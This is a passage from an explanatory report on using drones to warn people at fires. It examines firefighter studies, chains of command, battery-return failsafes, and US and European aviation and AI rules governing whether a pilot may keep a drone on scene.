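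The larger drone, a DJI Matrice 30, gave an overhead view and carried a loudspeaker and a spotlight for addressing people, including telling them to clear access roads and entrances. The smaller one, a DJI Avata, searched for victims inside the building or among the trees. A drone officer stood beside the commander with a tablet and passed on the important information.

The firefighters in these trials thought the drones were flying themselves, but hidden pilots were controlling them. Software would make different mistakes from a human pilot, so the trials are better evidence about lights, sounds and screens than about autonomous flight.

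The exercises also suggest how long a drone might realistically be alone at a fire. The drones took off from a base 1,500 metres away one minute after the alarm, and the volunteers needed another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive. The warehouse drone, with its 40-minute battery, would still have at least half its charge by then. But against the same headwind as in the warehouse example, a drone with a 25-minute battery would be due home after about 18 minutes in the air, before the slower crews arrived.

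### Light, sound and the tablet

The larger drone addressed someone by turning towards them and flashing its spotlight twice. Li and colleagues chose light and sound because both work at a distance and need almost no training. They rejected gestures, partly because firefighters often can't move their hands freely.

The firefighters found the visual signals adequate. In separate field trials by Boonyard and colleagues, firefighters described a drone's lights as generally effective and easy to interpret. A beam can also show a crew where a victim is, so nobody has to describe the location over the radio.

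Sound and the tablet fared worse. Li and colleagues found that information overload was a key problem with both. The tablet showed three video streams, a map, a box of colour-coded messages and a list of incidents in order of priority, all at once. Everyone in earshot hears spoken messages, so people also have to work out whether a message is for them.

Firefighters also thought that having to interact with a drone instantly would be inefficient, because it takes up memory they need during an emergency. Yet both they and the commanders believed that the drone's information could go to the whole team, not just the commander. These preferences conflict, and one way to reconcile them would be to give everyone the simplest signals, such as a beam on a victim, and leave the video to the drone officer.

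### An alarm among firefighters at work

A drone can point a spotlight at one person, but everyone within earshot hears its siren. When designing their system, Li and colleagues realized that people might ignore a spoken message meant for them if the spotlight isn't on them. Others may think the message is for them when it isn't, because people in an emergency tend to treat any information as potentially important. In the first exercise, a warning meant for one person could have reached 47 others, including 30 working firefighters.

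Firefighters also listen for their own alarms. A device on their breathing apparatus sounds when the wearer stops moving, and many US departments use air horn blasts to order everyone out of a building. If a drone's siren resembled either, a crew could go looking for a colleague who is fine, or leave a building it should be searching. A fire service should therefore use speech for the drone's fire warning, starting with the place it is meant for, such as "you in the loading bay". While it speaks, the drone can turn and flash its spotlight, though this helps less in thick smoke or bright sun, or if the person is looking the other way.

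Crews also need to trust the source of a warning before they act on it. Li and colleagues cite Karl Weick's analysis of the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, which killed 13 firefighters. Weick attributed the deaths partly to poor communication and distrust of the foreman's decisions. The foreman had burnt a patch of grass and told his men to lie down in it, but they ran on, probably because the order made no sense to them. Firefighters may well ignore a drone's warning too if they first hear one at a real fire, so their training should include these warnings.

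People react to the sound of a drone even when it has no loudspeaker. Ray and colleagues, whose review covers the Boulder rescue team, report that the sound roused one missing person enough to call for help. In a police search, the people being pursued stayed in a ditch when they heard a drone because they believed it could easily see them. A warehouse worker wouldn't have their reasons to hide, but someone who doesn't know why a drone is there may also stay put, which is another argument for using words rather than a siren.

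The balance changes once a crew has arrived, so the draft rule could let the drone give its automatic warning only if no crew has taken over the area. The commander should decide when a crew has taken over, because a fire engine can be parked at the front of a warehouse for several minutes before anyone reaches the person at the back. The commander could still ask for a warning after that.

### A person on the radio

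Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 firefighting professionals in Thailand for *Firefighting with Drone Assistance*. In their paper on partial automation, they report that these firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to relying only on an autonomous drone. One coordinator said the drone's automatic alerts were sometimes ambiguous, so the team waited for a pilot to confirm them before acting.

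Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this view is, and it concerns updates to firefighters, not warnings to the public. Waiting for confirmation is sensible when the alert is about a hot spot on a roof, but the earlier comparison suggests that delaying a warning to someone beside the fire would usually do more harm than a false alarm.

Other interviews point the same way on information and control:

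- Canadian firefighters and people who had called 911 were interviewed in a study that Li and colleagues summarise. The responders wanted precise information and reliable communication, and doubted that drones could make decisions in an emergency.
- Firefighters in a later study of drone swarms, also summarised by Li and colleagues, wanted to be able to set how much the drones do by themselves.
- *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* draws on 18.5 hours of conversation with 15 firefighters from around the world about their operations, their present use of drones and the problems they face.
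- Schmidt and Zweiger (2026), in *Adoption and Use of Drones in Volunteer Fire Brigades*, found from interviews and focus groups in Austria that technology itself mattered less than how brigades are alerted, the law, staffing, training and whether people trust each other.

The Austrian result fits the Thai one. If trust between people determines whether a brigade uses its drone, a familiar voice on the radio may matter more than a better alert. Another possibility is to put the drone itself on the crew's radio channel. *Roger That* (Lautenbach and Cauchard, 2026) studies firefighters' perspectives on this idea. It would spare bystanders the noise but add to radio traffic that is already heavy at a large fire.

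Keeping a dedicated pilot on duty at all hours is expensive. A fire service must fill 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. *Drone Programs in Tennessee Public Safety Agencies* (Su, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of police, fire and emergency management agencies that received 73 responses. The 37 agencies that reported their number of certified pilots had four on average, but 12 had only one, four had none, and only eight had five or more. Many of the pilots presumably have other duties. Better-funded programmes can also be short of pilots. Montgomery County has approval for about 30 but operates with closer to 20, according to Autonomy Global's *Drone as First Responder Lessons Learned*.

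For many departments, the realistic choice is therefore between an automatic warning and no warning. Firefighters who would prefer to hear from a pilot might accept an automatic warning if the alternative were none, but interviewers would have to ask them about that specific choice to find out.

### Who can tell the drone to stay

Someone on the ground can see that a person needs more time, but can't normally give the drone an order. Ray and colleagues describe the chain of command that the Boulder team uses, which follows the standard US system for managing incidents:

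1. The *incident commander* sets the objectives and priorities.
2. The *operations chief* manages the response on the ground and in the air.
3. The *air group supervisor* plans the flying and is responsible for the safety of the aircraft.
4. The *flight controller* assigns the drones, manages take-offs and landings, and arranges for one to replace another while batteries are changed.
5. The *pilot in command* leads the team that flies the drone.

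On a small incident, one person may hold several of these roles. When five different people fill them, a question from the pilot to the incident commander passes through four hand-overs, and the answer passes through four more. If each hand-over took 10 seconds, the exchange would take 80 seconds. The warehouse drone's display warns the pilot two minutes before the drone is due home, so the answer would arrive in time only if everyone replied promptly.

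Deciding in advance would be quicker. The briefing when the commander takes over could cover whether the pilot may extend a warning and whether the drone may be sacrificed. The conflict between warning people and flying home is most likely before that briefing, when the full chain of command may not exist yet. The procedure has to name someone who can decide during those minutes, most plausibly the pilot.

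The people in this chain also want different things from the drone. Firefighters on the ground want few interruptions and clear signals. The pilot has to fly and study the video at the same time, which Ray and colleagues call a significant challenge at long range and low altitude over rough ground. The Boulder team therefore often has a second person watch the video. Another team member may write down take-off times, landing times and battery levels. The incident commander needs an overview of the whole fire, and losing the only aerial view could matter more to the commander than to the crew at the back of the building. But the evidence about commanders is limited, since Li and colleagues interviewed only one who had run the operation.

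The Boulder team also rarely used automatic search patterns on its 2016–2021 missions, because they took too long to set up and didn't suit mixed terrain, where a ditch deserves a closer look than an open field. It never used autonomous functions at wildfires. Drones have improved since then, but rescuers are still unlikely to use a warning function that the pilot has to configure at the scene.

### What fire services have put in writing

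A department's procedures are binding, unlike preferences expressed in interviews. Departments that describe their programmes in the trade press stress the need for written rules. Firehouse's *How DFR Changes Fireground Situational Awareness* (2026) lists "policy before aircraft" and the importance of training among Louisville's lessons. FireRescue1's *Beyond the aircraft* (2026) credits training, policy and integration into operations with turning Queen Creek's drones from an experiment into an everyday resource. New York's fire department, the largest in the US, has had 14 years to learn the same things, according to Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026).

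Setting policy before buying a drone matters especially for battery settings. A department that buys first starts with settings someone else chose, such as PX4's default, which only warns the pilot when the battery is low.

The Tennessee survey gives the clearest picture of how far agencies have got. About two thirds of those that answered the question had written drone policies. The most common topics were:

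| Topic | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Operational guidelines | 23 |
| Incident reports | 20 |
| Training | 20 |
| Privacy and data protection | 19 |
| Data storage | 17 |
| Requests for public records | 12 |
| Community engagement | 11 |

The survey doesn't separately list rules on battery reserves, flight over crews, loudspeaker messages or the authority to keep a drone at the scene, so it can't show how many agencies have them. These could all come under "operational guidelines". Thirteen agencies require a supervisor's or legal approval before a flight, but that requirement doesn't cover when the drone leaves the scene.

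The agencies didn't seem worried about their procedures. When a survey asked them to rate nine challenges from 1 to 3, they rated funding highest, at 2.74, and a lack of operating procedures lowest, at 1.64. Most respondents were chiefs or other leaders, and pilots might have ranked the challenges differently.

The equipment may explain part of this. Only five agencies reported drones with loudspeakers, so most of the 37 with drone programmes don't yet face the choice between warning someone and flying home. None reported a parachute, which would make a fall less dangerous. Twelve agencies have only one drone, so they can't send a replacement of their own. A written rule would be most valuable to agencies that have a loudspeaker and only one drone.

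The Center for Public Safety Excellence (CPSE), a US non-profit that helps accredit fire departments, is preparing guidance that could fill the gap. In May and June 2026 it surveyed the chiefs of accredited departments about drone-as-first-responder programmes. According to Firehouse's *CSPE Center for Innovation Releases Fourth Strategic Scan*, the resulting report covers how many departments run or share a programme, which calls the drones go to, how departments pilot them, and how the video changes the response. For example, a chief may raise the alarm level or send fewer engines.

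These topics all concern information for the fire service rather than warnings for people below. Firefighters ask for this kind of information in interviews, and most drones are equipped to provide it. CPSE is also writing a guide to ethical and successful programmes, based on three one-hour discussions with representatives of seven departments. One participant, the chief of the Poudre Fire Authority, mentioned airspace coordination and linking live video to dispatch as shared challenges.

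The guide would be a good place for four questions that every department with a speaker drone should answer in writing:

- How much charge must the drone have when it lands, and who may allow less?
- May it fly or hover over crews, and how do they find out that it is coming?
- Which recorded messages may it play without approval, and when must it stop?
- Who may order it to stay before the incident commander arrives, and who afterwards?

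Departments could answer these questions differently. Losing one drone matters less to a city with a dozen than to a volunteer brigade. The Thai firefighters wanted departments to share equipment, which would save money, but each loss would then leave several towns without a drone.

### Would they give up the drone?

None of these studies reports asking responders directly whether they would sacrifice a drone to keep warning someone. Li and colleagues came closest, with interviews on general impressions, the drones' performance, interaction, autonomy, and accountability for what the drones did. Battery charge and losing the drone were not among the five topics, though the analysis had categories for responsibility and moral decisions. Among agencies' motivations for using drones in the Tennessee survey, responder safety and community safety scored highest, at 4.56 and 4.52 out of 5, while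 reducing costs scored 3.00. These ratings suggest that chiefs would put a life before the price of a drone, but they don't show what chiefs would do if the chance of saving someone were small, or if the drone might be needed at the next call.

A study could describe a drone with just enough charge to get home while someone is finding their way out through smoke, and ask whether it should stay. The researchers could create eight versions of this scenario by varying whether it is the department's only drone, whether people are underneath it, and whether the crew is one minute away or five. Crews, pilots and commanders should answer separately, because each would bear a different part of the loss.

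The study would need more people than the interviews so far. If 60% of 25 firefighters chose to have the drone stay, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, too wide to tell whether a majority agreed. With 100 firefighters it would be about 10 points, and comparing roles or versions would take even more people. The best time to ask is straight after an exercise in which the drone has flown home, or stayed, on a false low-battery reading. Li and colleagues ran their trials in the field because taking part can raise new concerns and settle old ones, and a firefighter who has just watched the drone leave may answer differently from one who has only read about it.

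## What do regulators and standards require?

US aviation law puts human life before the aircraft, which gives some support to a firefighter who would rather lose the drone than cut short a warning. But neither US nor European law specifies when a drone's software should keep it on the scene and when it should fly it home. Most of the rules are meant to limit the harm drones could do, and very few address their benefits.

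### The pilot's responsibility under Part 107

Part 107 is the FAA's rule for civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It makes the remote pilot "directly responsible" for the flight and gives the pilot "final authority" over it (eCFR, *Part 107*, 2016). The pilot must be able to direct the drone and must ensure that a loss of control would not put people in undue danger. An incident commander can ask the pilot to keep the drone over the warehouse, but the pilot can refuse, and answers to the FAA for the result.

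A pilot may depart from any rule in Part 107 as far as necessary to deal with an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action. The FAA can then ask for a written report. The agency first proposed leaving out this exception, reasoning that a small drone can simply land. It added the exception after commenters objected that landing isn't always safe, for example when a helicopter is approaching from below.

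The FAA (2016) wrote in its explanation of the final rule that the pilot "must always prioritize the safety of human life above all other considerations". The pilot may not endanger anyone to save the drone, and the FAA expects the pilot to sacrifice the drone if it becomes a danger to people.

The FAA uses the dictionary meaning of "emergency", a serious situation that is "unexpected and unforeseen". A pilot who foresees an emergency before take-off has to delay the flight, cancel it or change the plan to stay within the rules.

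Planning well makes it harder for a department to claim that an emergency was unforeseen. A drone on its way to a fire may well find people in danger, and a department with a written rule for low batteries has clearly foreseen those too. The FAA might still accept that a particular event was unforeseen, such as a worker coming out of a building that everyone believed was empty. But a department shouldn't rely on the emergency power for something its own procedures describe, so the planned warning has to be legal without that power.

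The FAA also declined to prescribe how pilots should respond to an emergency, because the safest response in the countryside may be wrong in a city. For example, it said that a pilot who loses the radio link may declare an emergency if the drone might hit someone, but that a lost link may not be an emergency if no people or crewed aircraft are nearby.

### Battery reserve and automatic return

The FAA's original proposal required enough power for the planned flight plus five minutes. The final rule dropped the five minutes, so the pilot only has to check before take-off that the drone has enough power for the planned flight.

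In guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.49 Preflight familiarization, inspection, and actions for aircraft operation*, the agency goes slightly further and tells pilots to make sure the drone has enough power to reach a normal landing. They can use the manufacturer's power consumption tables or an onboard system that warns them when power is getting too low to continue.

The draft rule meets the final version of Part 107. It would have failed the proposed version, which required a five-minute reserve, because a 10% reserve gives the warehouse drone less than five minutes of flight.

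Several commenters asked the FAA to require an automatic return, and two wanted it specifically for low batteries. The FAA refused because pilots can protect people in other ways, such as putting up netting, posting guards to keep bystanders out, or having people stay under cover. The company Airware wanted drones to have some automatic response to a fault but warned that a simple return could send a drone into a building. The FAA also decided against requiring a system that forcibly ends the flight, partly because the drone could come down on people.

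Part 107 allows a drone that only warns its pilot about a low battery, and also one that flies home by itself, as long as the pilot can direct it.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Under Part 107, the pilot has to be able to see the drone and may fly only one at a time. A drone-as-first-responder programme needs permission to fly outside these limits. It can get a waiver from Part 107, or a government agency can fly its drones as *public aircraft* under Part 91, the general flight rules for all aircraft. According to the FAA's *Waivers Issued*, the faster Part 91 process can cover flights beyond the pilot's sight, over people and over moving vehicles, subject to safety measures.

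Three kinds of waiver are relevant to the warehouse. Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* describes a tactical waiver for extreme emergencies. Police1, a news site for police, describes a "shielded operations" waiver that isn't restricted to emergencies. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026) covers the waiver written for drone-as-first-responder programmes.

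| Permission | Main limits | Enough for a warehouse 2 km from the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical waiver | 1,500 feet (457 m) from the pilot, and no more than 50 feet above the nearest obstacle | No |
| Shielded operations waiver | One mile (1.6 km) beyond sight | Probably not |
| First-responder waiver | 200 feet (61 m) high, or 400 feet (122 m) with equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft | Yes, if the approved area includes it |

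A failsafe can break these limits without anyone noticing. A drone running PX4 normally climbs to 60 metres (197 feet) above its launch point before it flies home, which is just within the lower limit. If the dock stands on a roof 10 metres high, the drone would return at about 230 feet above the street. A department with the 200-foot waiver needs to lower the return height, after checking that the route home is still clear of buildings.

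eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives the pilot of a public aircraft the same final authority and emergency power. Part 91 differs on reserves, requiring a helicopter or other rotorcraft flying by sight to take off with enough fuel to reach its first landing place and then fly for another 20 minutes. Those 20 minutes would take half of the warehouse drone's battery.

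Such rules were written for traditional crewed aircraft, so the FAA has to grant relief from them before many drones can fly (Federal Register, 2026). A department that flies under Part 91 should check which reserve its waiver or certificate sets. The 20-minute rule applies at take-off, so a pilot who later uses some of the reserve for a warning doesn't break it.

### Part 108 is still not final

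The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to replace case-by-case waivers with standing rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress gave the agency 16 months to finish the rule, and it missed the December 7, 2026 deadline. An earlier deadline, set by an executive order, had passed in April. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since July 10 and still had it on the morning of December 8.

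One dispute is over whether some crewed aircraft should have to yield to drones if the aircraft don't broadcast their position, as the proposal would require. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the two rounds drew more than 3,800 comments, many from public safety agencies.

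The proposal relies on drones that need little or no manual control. An operations supervisor would be responsible for an organisation's flights, and a flight coordinator would monitor the drones and intervene if needed. Operators would also need training programmes, detailed records, staff who are fit for duty, and cybersecurity measures, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

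The proposed Part 108 would require operators to follow the manufacturer's instructions when flying, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Part 107 has no such general duty. If a manual tells the pilot never to cancel a low-battery return, a pilot who cancels it to warn people could break Part 108 even if nobody is hurt. Fire services should read the manual's battery section before they buy a drone, and ask the manufacturer to allow for warnings.

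Day, who writes about public safety for Autonomy Global, warned that the proposal appeared to end the existing Part 107 waivers, on which some departments have built their programmes. The drone industry's trade association has asked for a way to move from those waivers to the new rules. Until the FAA publishes the final text, departments have to operate under their current waivers.

| US rules | Battery reserve | Automation | Human intervention |
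|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | Enough power for the planned flight, with no fixed reserve | Allowed, with no failsafe required | The pilot must be able to direct the drone |
| Part 91 with a waiver | 20 minutes for rotorcraft, unless the FAA has set another figure | Depends on the waiver | The pilot has final authority |
| Part 108, as proposed | Unsettled until the final text appears | Expects highly automated drones | A flight coordinator monitors and can intervene |

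### Fire drones in Europe

The EU sorts drone flights by risk. The *open* category covers low-risk flights within the pilot's sight and needs no authorisation. The *specific* category covers most flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the operator normally has to assess the risk and get an authorisation. The *certified* category is for flights about as risky as those of crewed aircraft.

Fire brigades may fall outside all three. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes firefighting and search and rescue carried out by or on behalf of a public authority. National law then applies, and must give "due regard" to the EU's safety objectives, unless the country chooses to apply the EU rules to these flights. A brigade therefore has to check which rules its country applies, since they may differ from those across the border, even for the same drone.

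The EU's product rules are similar to the FAA's approach. Most larger drones in the open category must warn the pilot of a low battery early enough for a safe landing, but they don't have to fly home by themselves. In the specific category, the battery reserve and the response to a low battery depend on the operator's authorisation and manual.

Under EU law, a flight is *autonomous* only if the pilot can't intervene. The official guidance excludes from this definition periods when a lost link or an emergency procedure cuts the pilot off. A warehouse drone that loses its link and finishes its one-minute warning is therefore still legally an automatic drone. The operator has to plan for the lost link, but doesn't need permission for an autonomous flight.

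The United Kingdom kept the EU's drone regulation when it left the Union and has since amended it. Its Civil Aviation Authority has issued exemptions that let emergency services exceed some normal limits when lives are at risk. Recklessly or negligently endangering people or property with an aircraft remains an offence under these exemptions. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

### How SORA counts people on the ground

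In the specific category, operators commonly assess risk with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. An international group of aviation authorities called JARUS developed it, and the UK introduced its own version in 2025.

SORA first gives the flight a ground risk class, based on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people who live or gather in the area. In version 2.5, a drone up to 1 metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second gets these classes:

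| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 50 | 3 |
| 50 to 500 | 4 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 5 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 6 |

The operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or showing that most people are indoors. The resulting class and the risk of hitting other aircraft together determine how much evidence of safety the authority demands.

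Credit for people being indoors is hard to justify at a fire, because a working alarm brings people outside, where a falling drone could hit them. A fire service that wants to use this credit should apply it to the drone's route, not to the scene.

SORA also uses "emergency" more narrowly than a firefighter would, to mean that control of the operation has been lost. The person beside the burning warehouse doesn't create an emergency in this sense. In an emergency, the response may be to land at once or end the flight. When something goes wrong but the drone is still under control, the operator follows a *contingency* procedure, such as flying home.

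The scoring also gives no credit for people the drone might save. A shoe delivery and a fire warning get the same ground risk class if the same drone flies over the same streets. This makes sense for a method that measures danger from aircraft, but the fire service can't use SORA to decide whether a warning is worth the risk. It has to make that comparison separately and include any longer stay in the procedures it submits for approval.

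### What the AI Act means for drones

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. Hovering isn't safe for a drone with 5% battery left, so a button that only stopped it in mid-air wouldn't be enough.

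Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the drone, however, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft, including drones, to aviation law. Article 108 requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that performs a safety function. The maker of a firefighter drone won't have a human-oversight duty of this kind until such a rule exists.

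Under the Act, AI that dispatches firefighters and other emergency services, or sets their priorities, is high-risk in its own right. A system that ranks emergency calls and decides which one gets the drone would probably count, so Article 14 would apply to it directly.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as dispatching, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). For the drone itself, the August 2028 date matters less than when the aviation rules arrive.

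Even then, the rules may not cover the whole drone. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to respond, and its introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that detects people in video clearly meets the definition, while PX4's instruction to return at 7% battery almost certainly doesn't. The software that enforces SLEEC rules is harder to classify, because the definition also includes some systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

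### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the rules that would link the AI Act to aviation, but none of this work is binding on fire drones yet. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply those specifications to each part of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but doesn't mention the second. EASA also published a draft of new technical guidance in June and accepted comments on it until August 12.

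EASA's paper divides AI into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Example for the warehouse drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorts old flight videos for a training library |
| 1 | Helps a person decide | Marks a possible person for the pilot |
| 2 | Acts by itself under human oversight | Starts a warning that the pilot can stop |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Warns and leaves with nobody watching |

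The draft rule for the warehouse drone would put it at level 2 if its person detector helps trigger the warning. If one pilot supervised so many drones that nobody could realistically intervene, the same software would be closer to level 3.

EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and who is responsible when the system acts by itself. If a supplier claimed that a pilot could approve every alarm within two seconds, regulators should reject that role as unrealistic. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. A detector would need less evidence if a pilot checks every result than if it can set off a siren by itself.

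### Technical standards

Standards describe good practice in more detail than the law does. They become binding only when a law, a contract or a department's own policy adopts them. Even when they aren't binding, a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful department would have done.

NFPA 2400, from the US National Fire Protection Association, covers how public safety organisations set up and run small-drone programmes, what pilots and observers must be able to do, and how to maintain the equipment. A department could use it as a framework for its own low-battery procedure, including who may extend a warning.

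ASTM F3269 deals more directly with the drone's software. It describes how to keep a function that is too complex to verify fully within safe limits. A simpler, more trustworthy *monitor* tracks the aircraft. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch transfers control to a thoroughly tested *recovery function*.

In the warehouse drone, the complex function would be the software that detects people and plans the warning. The monitor would compare the remaining charge with the charge needed to fly home, and the recovery function would fly the drone back. The limit that triggers the return has to leave enough charge to complete it. A limit of 7% would be too low here, because the drone needs 14% to get home against the wind.

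The standard also allows for several recovery functions, such as flying home, going to a rally point and landing at once. The designer has to decide which comes first, and F3269 can then help make sure that the drone follows those priorities. It doesn't provide a way to determine whether a figure in smoke is a person.

At wildfires, US agencies follow the drone operations standards of the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which brings together federal, state and other fire agencies. The main concern is helicopters and air tankers flying low over the fire, so the drone crew has to coordinate with whoever manages the airspace and plan what the drone will do if it loses its link. A drone that automatically climbs 60 metres to return home could enter a helicopter's path.

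The FAA can also close the airspace around a wildfire. A drone that is helping may typically fly there only under the direction of the official in charge of the response. If that official orders drones out to make way for an air tanker, the pilot can't keep one there to finish warning someone. The pilot should report that person's position at once so that a crew or another aircraft can take over.

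### A pilot cancels the return to keep an alarm sounding

Suppose a US fire department flies the warehouse drone under Part 107, with a waiver for flight beyond the pilot's sight. At 19% charge, the autopilot starts flying it home. Someone is still standing near the fire, so the pilot cancels the return and keeps the alarm sounding.

Cancelling is legal in itself, unless the waiver requires the automatic return. Part 107 doesn't require the function, and the pilot has final authority over the flight. Whether the pilot breaks a rule depends on what happens next:

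| What the pilot does | Likely position under Part 107 |
|---|---|
| Warns for up to two more minutes, then flies home | Allowed, though the drone will arrive almost empty, so the pilot should have a closer landing place ready |
| Stays longer, then lands in an empty yard | Allowed if the yard is clear, even if the fire later destroys the drone |
| Stays until the drone falls on empty ground | Hard to defend, because the pilot could have landed it under control |
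| Hovers above people until the drone falls | Probably breaks the rules on flying over people and on reckless operation |

Pilots must also stop flying when the drone is no longer in a condition for safe operation. The FAA explains that this means landing at the first safe place. The agency mainly had mechanical faults in mind, so it isn't certain that a low battery alone would count. But once the drone can no longer reach a safe landing place, the pilot would struggle to argue that it was still safe to fly.

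A drone may legally fly over people only if they are taking part in the drone operation, they are under a roof or in a parked vehicle that gives reasonable protection, or the drone qualifies for one of the FAA's categories for flight over people. Firefighters don't become part of the drone operation just by working at the same fire. The draft rule avoids this problem by requiring the drone to stay about 100 metres to one side.

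The emergency power could excuse a brief pass over someone if there was no other way to prevent a serious accident, but it would be a weak excuse for a long hover that the department had planned. Under FAA guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency*, pilots should also choose emergency actions that minimise injury and damage.

Part 107 does not limit how loud the alarm can be. The federal workplace noise rule limits employees to 15 minutes a day at 115 decibels, although it does not cover every public fire department. The louder of the two Japanese test drones would reach about 110 decibels at 3 metres, extrapolating from its reading at 400 metres. A one-minute warning at that distance would stay within the workplace limit.

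The remote pilot is accountable to the FAA for the flight, even if the commander gave the order or the software started the alarm on its own. If someone is hurt, a court may also examine the role of the department, which chose the settings, trained the pilot and wrote the procedure. State laws differ in how much they protect public agencies from injury claims. The manufacturer may be liable if a defective battery reading or failsafe caused the drone to fall. In the EU, new product liability rules that explicitly cover software apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

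**What does the pilot have to report?** Under Part 107, the pilot has to tell the FAA within 10 days if anyone was seriously injured or lost consciousness, or if the flight caused more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Cancelling the return or losing the drone doesn't require a report by itself, even if a $15,000 drone burns in an empty yard. If the pilot used the emergency power, the FAA may ask for a detailed written explanation.

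The operator must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, immediately if anyone dies or is seriously injured. This applies to public aircraft too. Waivers can add reporting duties. Part 107 doesn't require a flight recorder, so the department should save the video, the battery log and the time of each order if it wants to show why the pilot stayed.

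In Europe, the requirements depend more on paperwork done beforehand. A private company flying in the specific category has to follow its authorisation. If the approved procedure is to fly home at a certain battery level, cancelling the return may breach the authorisation, so the procedure should say when the pilot may stay longer. For a public fire brigade outside the EU rules, national law determines what the pilot may do and must report.

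None of these texts expressly puts warning people above getting the drone back. The FAA's statement that human life comes before everything else is the closest. Read broadly, it supports a pilot who gives up the drone to finish a warning. But the FAA wrote it about drones that endanger people, and it appears in the explanation of Part 107, not in the rule. It doesn't oblige a pilot to keep the drone there to warn someone who is in danger from the fire rather than the drone. It also limits how long the pilot can keep the drone there, because a drone with an empty battery becomes a danger to the person being warned.
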